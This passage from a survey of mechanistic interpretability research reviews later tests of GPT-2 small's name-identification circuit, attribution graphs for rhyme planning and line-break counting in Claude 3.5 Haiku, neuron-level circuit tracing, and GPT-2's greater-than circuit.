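The largest gap in the explanation is the MLP layers. Ablating the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, which means that the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating any later one alone had little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later layers therefore matter as a group, but the circuit does not describe what they do. The team also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what the rescaling steps between layers do.

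The circuit is also an average over many prompts. In the companion post, the team reported that the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40 per cent, and they could not explain this variation. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one most active overall. The meaning of the sentence may also matter. For example, someone could give a bone to a dog but is more likely to give a kiss to a person. The circuit has no component for such differences.

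## Later tests of the GPT-2 name circuit

Several teams have rerun experiments on the same name task in GPT-2 small. Their results mostly support Wang and colleagues' account of which heads matter, but they cast more doubt on the 87 per cent faithfulness score and on the simple rule the heads were thought to follow.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues' score of 87 per cent is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score with different versions of the test. They identified six choices researchers have to make, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same choices.

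One choice in the faithfulness test is whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of heads with specific connections between them, but they ablated only heads. This left extra connections in place, such as those from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. Miller and colleagues report in a post also called *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* that the average score rose to nearly 150 per cent when they instead ablated every connection outside the circuit. This version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, but its result is further from 100 per cent than theirs.

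Other details also changed the score:

- Replacing outputs with those from a single control prompt, instead of an average over many, lowered it. The effect was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") scored higher than prompts that mention it second.
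- Averaging over more control prompts raised it. An average over only about four prompts was enough to reproduce the published 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues suspect that such a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong answers instead of just removing information.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100 per cent. Scored separately, the prompts get 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. If the model's difference on a prompt is only 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 10,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found some scores above 10,000 per cent and few close to 100 per cent. The published figure therefore describes the average well but is little guide to the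 result on any one sentence.

### Scores above 100 per cent

A circuit can outscore the full model when it omits components that lower the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If the circuit's components add 4 to this difference and the rest of the model subtracts 1, the full model scores 3 and the circuit alone scores 4, or 133 per cent of the full model's score. A score above 100 per cent therefore means that the explanation is incomplete rather than especially good.

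Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing outputs with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit must include the components that produce it. Averages over control prompts preserve that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. In the comments on the post, the team agreed with a reader that averages over general web text would act much like zeros. The result therefore depends on which texts a study averages over, so reporting only that it used averages is not enough.

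Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its correct circuit was known. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Ablating this connection with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but ablating it with outputs from another input preserves the information, so the connection looks unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods found it perfectly.

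The size of the name circuit also depends on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in which of the two names is repeated. In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to reach the study's threshold of 0.9, and four were needed to reach 0.95. The best pair of heads scored 0.466 and the best single head 0.073. The other heads in the published circuit may still contribute, since Wang and colleagues were trying to trace the whole computation, including backup heads.

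### When both names are repeated

If the model chooses only by excluding repeated names, it should have no way to choose when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on the full model, but not on the circuit alone. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the model and the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their first variant, they inserted "Mary was happy" just before the clause where John gives someone a drink. In the second, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary, the right answer, appeared three times and John twice.

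| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model still preferred the right name on average. Its logit difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" about 89 per cent of the two names' combined probability. The rule is therefore at best an incomplete description of the model. The circuit did even better than the model, although it was supposed to consist of heads that follow the rule.

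Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high score to the way it was tested. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original prompts mentioned Mary only once. To run the circuit alone, the researchers ablate every other path, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit then detects only the subject's repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. They call this S2 hacking because S2 is the label for the second mention of the subject.

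The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". The difference begins in duplicate-token head 3.0 and passes through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still tends to get the answer right.

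The team repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and no new name movers. To describe the full model, they had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. The added connections carry information about the extra mentions of "Mary", which makes the circuit less accurate, like the full model. The ratio of circuit to model fell to about 0.77 for the first variant and 0.79 for the second.

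This is good evidence that the heads are not specific to the original sentences. However, the expanded circuits recover less of the model's behaviour than the original circuit did on its own prompts, and both variants use sentences very similar to the original ones. The team also did not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first in the prompt, and the model did better when that name was the right answer.

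### Circuits found on one template

Wang and colleagues looked for one circuit across all their templates. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used an automatic method to find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt, then tested each circuit on the other kinds. These tests show whether prompts for the same task depend on the same connections, although the circuits are not the published one.

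Their score compares the circuit with both the full model and an empty circuit:

score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit and G is the full model. ∅ is a run with every component ablated by replacing its output with its output on a control prompt. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, the result is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8. Scores can exceed 1 or fall below 0, as in Miller and colleagues' tests.

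The team tested several versions of the task. In ABBA prompts the right answer comes first ("When Mary and John … John gave"), and in BABA prompts it comes second. Passive prompts end with "John was given a drink by". Prompts with three people have two givers and one recipient, and letter prompts replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Each circuit kept the 5 per cent of GPT-2 small's connections that a gradient-based estimate ranked as most important. The rows show which prompts the team used to find a circuit, and the columns show which prompts they tested it on:

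| Found on | ABBA | BABA | Passive | Three people | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, where BABA's own circuit scored 0.85. The BABA circuit lost little on ABBA prompts, scoring 0.55 against 0.59 for ABBA's own circuit. Rai and colleagues compared seven pairs of prompt types in GPT-2 small and counted a transfer as a failure if the loss was larger than sampling noise could explain. In six pairs, the transfer worked in one direction only. In the seventh, which paired ordinary names with letters, it failed in both directions. The circuits in that pair shared 30 per cent of their combined connections, compared with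 58 per cent for circuits found on two halves of the same prompt set.

The table also shows that the search method does not always find the best circuit of a given size. On passive prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.85, while the circuit found on those prompts scored only 0.52. The scores in the three-person column are harder to interpret because GPT-2 small gets only 60.8 per cent of those prompts right.

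Rai and colleagues therefore tried two other search methods. Ablating each connection directly gave the same asymmetry, with the ABBA circuit scoring 0.54 on BABA prompts and the BABA circuit scoring 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The circuits for names and letters again transferred poorly in both directions. A simpler gradient estimate gave circuits that barely worked even on their own type of prompt, scoring −0.12 on ABBA prompts and −0.85 on prompts with three people. The team warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from these circuits.

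A circuit can also score high while containing more than one mechanism. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the name task, and a name circuit scored 0.24 on the repeated sequences. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.63 on each. A circuit found on many templates might similarly combine several mechanisms.

Averages can also hide failures on particular words. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which the name circuit differed most from the full model. It measured the difference with KL divergence, which compares their probabilities for every possible next token and is 0 if they match. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Components outside the circuit may respond to romantic objects, although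 the test included only eight objects.

This test is stricter than the original claim requires, because Wang and colleagues tried to explain the choice between two names, not the probability of every token. The replacement outputs could also come from prompts with a different place and object, which disrupts more than the information about names. The result is still a useful warning against applying the circuit to single sentences.

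### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues drew much of their evidence for copy suppression in negative name mover 10.7 from the weights. They calculated how the head would change every token's logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. They then checked what the head attends to when earlier layers predict a particular token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the strongest match was an earlier copy of that token.

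GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to convert input tokens to vectors and to score possible next tokens, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the vector for a predicted token with the model's usual representation of an input token. The match became much weaker, which suggests the head responds specifically to predictions.

The team estimated that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect, based on a test that restricted both where the head attends and what it writes. When they restricted only where it attends, 95.2 per cent of the effect remained, compared with 81.1 per cent when they restricted only what it writes. Most of the unexplained part therefore seems to lie in what the head writes. The team also could not say exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word in a given text.

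*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tested a theory of self-repair on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and head 10.7, because earlier studies had already described the roles of these heads.

### Patching a single direction

Some researchers have tried to find the specific direction in a component's activations that carries a piece of information. They patch only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use for the task.

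For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but later layers don't use it. Later layers use the second number, but it is always 0 on these prompts, so neither number normally affects the choice of name.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two, and patch it from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt:

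new activation = old + (v·source − v·old) v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has changed the second number from 0 to 1, which may change the answer because later layers read that number. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model uses direction v to choose the name, when the patch has activated a pathway that was dormant on every ordinary prompt. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0), which has no effect because the second number stays at 0. A much larger effect from patching one direction than from patching the whole component is therefore a warning sign.

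Makelov and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on the name task and showed that it can occur with several directions at once. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They showed that it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so using it as a test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the 2023 study trained and evaluated its directions, but agreed that its examples had helped the field.

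The reply weakens the case for using the definition as a general test, but analysts still need evidence that a model uses a direction when it runs without patching. The problem does not directly undermine Wang and colleagues' list of heads, because they patched whole head outputs. It matters more when researchers try to find the exact direction that carries a piece of information, such as the position of the repeated name.

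### Which claims held

Variengien, who helped to find the circuit, thinks it is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the model's high logit difference. He adds that many more paths matter and that the team has no concise way to describe them. He also suspects that different names activate different structures in the model. The later tests fit this assessment:

| Original claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
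|---|---|---|
| The listed heads matter for the task | All 26 reappeared when both names were repeated | Held on similar prompts |
| The model excludes the repeated name | It usually finds the right name even when both are repeated | Narrowed |
| Two heads oppose the right name | Head 10.7 suppresses many kinds of predicted repetition | Held, as part of a broader role |
| One circuit covers all the templates | Automatically found circuits often transferred in only one direction | Narrowed, though the search methods are imperfect |
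| The circuit recovers 87 per cent of the logit difference | The average rose to nearly 150 per cent when researchers ablated connections | Depends on the metric |
| The circuit has 26 heads | Three heads passed a different test | Depends on the metric and threshold |

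## Rhymes and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks a name by describing its attention heads, but they left the MLP layers largely unexplained. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that breaks the MLP layers down into features but takes the attention patterns as given. They used it to trace behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model which Anthropic released in October 2024, including how the model finds a rhyme. Later that year, they worked out much of how it decides where to break a line of text. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside teams can only look for the same mechanisms in other models.

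### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoderₖ · residual streamₖ)

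imitated MLP output at layer m = Σ decoderₖ→ₘ · features at layer k, for all k up to m

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and activity in the features.

The cross-layer transcoder shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. On average, paths from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. However, the model itself may go through the steps that the shorter paths leave out.

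Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, they reported the transcoder's error in reproducing the MLP outputs, which was 21.7 per cent for the largest version (30 million features), compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model.

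The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team adjust it for each prompt. They add error terms that correct what the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position, and they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling steps at the values they had in the original model. The error terms guarantee that the adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

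With these parts frozen, features affect one another in a simple way:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "rabbit" feature receives 1.5 from a rhyme feature, 0.8 from an animal feature and −0.3 from an error term, for a total of 2.0. An analyst can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the third, because error terms have no inputs in the graph.

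The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the parts that most influence the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand. Grouping is necessary because many features are very narrow. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.

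The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check the effects. These tests are fairly coarse, because the team usually change several features at once and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. They found that the graphs predict effects a few layers later reasonably well, but effects many layers later much less well.

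Freezing attention also hides some mechanisms completely. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that token, the step that induction heads explain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their case studies show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how common it is.

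### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model that produces one token at a time could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also settle on the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. The researchers expected improvisation. Instead, the attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, before the second line began:

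1. The "it" at the end of the first line activates features for rhyming with that sound.
2. At the newline, these activate features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promote "rabbit" six words later, at the end of the line.

The team tested this by suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme, and by adding features for other words. Both interventions changed the probability of the last word. In one experiment, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem. This had an effect at the newline but at none of the other positions they tried.

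The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit". When they let it rewrite the whole line after an intervention, it often restructured the sentence so that it ended with the new word.

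Researchers repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using the "rabbit" or "green" feature, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", injecting the "green" feature led to "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." One "rabbit" example ended in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

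This is good evidence that Haiku can represent a word several tokens before writing it, and that this representation shapes the words in between. The suppression tests matter most because they show that the model was using the suppressed feature, whereas adding a strong feature shows only that the model will follow a plan it is given.

The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the evidence does not show that Haiku always plans its rhymes. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised. The presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" also doesn't show that the model compared the lines each would lead to. Since the planning features are active only at the newline, attention must carry their effect to later positions, but the analysis can't explain how because it holds attention patterns fixed.

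### Rhyme planning in open models

Other researchers can now build attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open library described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). For any model with trained transcoders, the library computes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. The website Neuronpedia provides an interface to the library and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

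In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this library to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. They argue that reading a future word from a model's activations satisfies neither condition, since the next output of a model that always produces 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict from its activations even though the model has nothing to plan.

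The simplest test needs only one word of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after that is "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which the models tend to produce anyway. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. The "accountant" features therefore seem to work partly through others that promote "an", which is backward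 planning on a very small scale.

When Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete couplets from 985 first lines, the larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but here the planned word did not shape the rest of the line as it had in Haiku. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards chosen words in ordinary prose, both kinds of planning did appear and increased with model size.

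In two of Google's open models, the rhyming sound seems easier to control than the exact word. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B at the newline after a line ending in "tight", to make the next line end in "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in the smaller model and 50 per cent in the larger one. Steering towards a family of rhymes worked better. The paper suggests that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

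Some of the disagreement over planning may come from what researchers count as evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from positions where replacing the activations changes the output to a different rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also used the second standard, and by that standard the open models studied so far support part of the Haiku result. Steering at the newline can influence the rhyme, but none of these studies has shown a planned rhyme shaping the whole line in an open model. The difference could come from model size or from the tools, since Hanna and Ameisen used ordinary transcoders, which may capture different features. Their study is also not fully independent of the Haiku study, because Ameisen worked on both.

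### Finding the end of a line

Many documents in language models' training data, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which do not come with a character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains much of how Haiku makes this prediction.

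The main example has lines of at most 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It is 42 characters long, so 8 remain. A space and "aluminum" take up 9 characters, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it takes up only 4 characters with its space, and Haiku writes it.

An attribution graph for this prompt suggested that the model tracks the characters used so far and the width of earlier lines, combines them into an estimate of the characters remaining, and compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. The team then studied each of these three stages on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

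### Counts on a curve

The team found that Haiku represents the count with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases. This is more complex than the simplest representation, a single number that grows along one direction, although a linear probe, which looks for such a direction, can predict the count very well from the residual stream (R² = 0.985). The curve detectors in InceptionV1 cover the possible orientations in a similar way to Haiku's ten features.

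The features mark points along a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. A second curve, at newline tokens, represents the width of the line that has just ended.

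Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve is more useful than a straight line. To keep 150 values far enough apart on a line, some vectors would have to be far longer than others. A curve can fold through several dimensions, so the values stay distinct while the vectors keep a similar length. The model can also rotate a curve, which the next stage requires.

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head in the first layer roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends only to the last newline, and its output represents a short line. Later its attention moves to recent tokens, and its output represents a longer line. Different heads switch at different distances from the newline, so their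 sum is more precise than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Comparing the count with the width

Heads that the team call boundary heads compare the two curves. Before a boundary head acts, the vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's QK matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is a certain distance from its limit, whatever the limit is.

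A simplified version with circles shows why this works. Suppose a count i lies at angle αi and a width k at angle αk. If a head rotates the count by an extra d steps, the match between them is

cos(α(k − i − d))

This is largest when k − i = d, meaning d characters remain. In the "aluminum" example, k − i is 50 − 42 = 8, so a head with d = 8 would respond most strongly. The networks that learned modular addition scored their answers with cosines in much the same way. Haiku's real curves are more complicated than circles, but the comparison relies on the same property.

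The first boundary head alone can't reliably distinguish how many characters remain, because its outputs are similar when 5 and when 17 are left. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs change most over ranges where the first head's output changes little. The sum of the three heads' outputs has a distinct value for each number of characters remaining.

In its late layers, Haiku represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, this boundary distinguished places that needed a line break from places that did not with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from words that Haiku did not predict.

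### Interventions and an illusion

The team ablated the dimensions that represent the character count. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They concluded that the model uses these dimensions for line breaking and not much else.

They then changed the count without changing the text:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 characters + average for c characters

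They did this in three early layers and at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, for many values of c. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether Haiku predicted a line break. A similar intervention on the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction. These experiments are stronger evidence than the ablation, because they test whether the model reads a particular value from the curve.

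The researchers also used their explanation to design a prompt that would disrupt the model's predictions. In records of changes to code, the symbols "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to "@@" in such records. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it too, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break.

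To test whether almost any odd insertion would do this, the team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that reduced it drastically were mostly symbols used in code, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention away. This supports the account of the counting heads, although the comparison used a single prompt.

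Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word has several tokens or when words of different lengths are equally plausible. They also left the MLP layers out of their explanation of the count, because attention heads affected it about four times as much.

### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in several families of open models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. They then trained probes to read the character count from each layer:

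| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 |

Pythia-410m did far better than GPT-2 XL, which is several times larger, so size alone does not explain these results. T-Tech suggest the difference comes from how much wrapped text the models saw in training. In the models that did well, the average activations for each count again formed a smooth curve. But three dimensions usually captured most of the curve, compared with six in Haiku, and the count was clearest in later layers.

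The curve therefore seems to be common, but T-Tech tested less of the mechanism than Gurnee and colleagues did. T-Tech did not intervene on the curve, so its probes may have found information that the models don't use. It also used only one line width, so the experiment can't show whether these models rotate one curve to compare it with another.

The right geometry may also not be enough for good line breaking. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained one version of a model to arrange its character counts on an idealised helix, and another on line breaking itself. The helix-trained version misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on line breaking.

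### Tracing circuits through neurons

Both Haiku studies depended on features learned by a separate network. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. From the features, they learned that the model represents the character count and the line width separately. However, a circuit made of such features might partly reflect how the separate network divides up the computation, rather than how the model does. Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons could avoid this problem and the need to train a transcoder.

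Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons and found that the features did better on every measure they used. In that comparison, they set all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues objected that this left out the simplest alternative, running the same kind of tracing on the neurons as they are.

The researchers compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features, using sentences that test whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does" rather than "do". They ranked neurons and features by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the autoencoder circuits needed a similar number of features. The researchers measured completeness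 by ablating the selected neurons, which removed nearly all of the behaviour.

Earlier studies made neurons look worse partly because they measured the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, an older method of estimating effects, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but a newer method called RelP closed the gap. The claim that neurons are about as sparse as autoencoder features therefore depends on how researchers choose the neurons, and it does not show that neurons are as sparse as the cross-layer features used for Haiku.

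Arora and colleagues also repeated one of the Haiku case studies. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had found that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect on this question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, led the model to name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of just one neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar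 questions.

A match across two models and two kinds of component makes it less likely that the Dallas circuit is an artefact of the transcoder. The match is not entirely independent, though, because the team knew which groups to expect and chose the 23 neurons by hand. Their method also freezes the attention patterns, so it has the same limitation as the Haiku graphs. A circuit of several hundred neurons is also too large for a person to understand easily, so a person or program has to group and label the neurons first.

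## Comparing and adding numbers in pretrained language models

Several teams have studied how general-purpose language models compare and add numbers. Some used different tools on the same models and described the mechanism differently, so their explanations may reflect the method as well as the model.

### Choosing a year after 1732

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. Many answers are right, so they could not use the logit difference between two names, as in the earlier study of the same model. They used probabilities instead:

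probability difference = total for years after the start year − total for all other years

GPT-2 small scored 81.7 per cent on average over 10,000 prompts. It favours end years within 15 to 20 years of the start year, perhaps because wars and dynasties in its training data rarely lasted longer.

For the control prompts, the team replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. Almost every end year is then possible, so a component that receives this input no longer helps to rule out years such as 15. Path patching with these prompts led to the following account:

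1. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the last position. When the team converted the heads' outputs into logits, the start year scored higher than any other token.
2. MLP layer 8 acts mainly through later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the output lowered the score by 14 per cent, while patching its paths through the later layers lowered it by 39 per cent.
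3. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. Layer 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them.

The team then gave the real start year only to the paths in this circuit and gave 01 to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about nine tenths of the full model's. When the team swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6 per cent, so the circuit is also necessary.

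Unlike the name circuit, this one includes an explanation of MLP layers, down to individual neurons. Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 hardly affect the task. None of them can compute "greater than" alone, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits and its activation only scales that pattern. For example, a neuron that favours years above 40 cannot move its cut-off to 60 when the start year changes, but a group of neurons can if different ones are active for different start years. The summed effects of the ten most important neurons gave a rough version of the right cut-off.

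Hanna and colleagues also found that the vectors entering the MLP layers were arranged in order of start year, but ablating the dimensions that showed this order hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all the start-year information that a linear method could find in the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7 per cent. This ordering may therefore be a poor guide to how the model makes the comparison.

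To see how general the circuit is, the team tried other prompts, with YY standing for any two digits:

| Prompt | Prediction | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | later years | recovers 98.8% of performance |
| "The price of that [luxury item] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | higher prices | recovers 88.9% |
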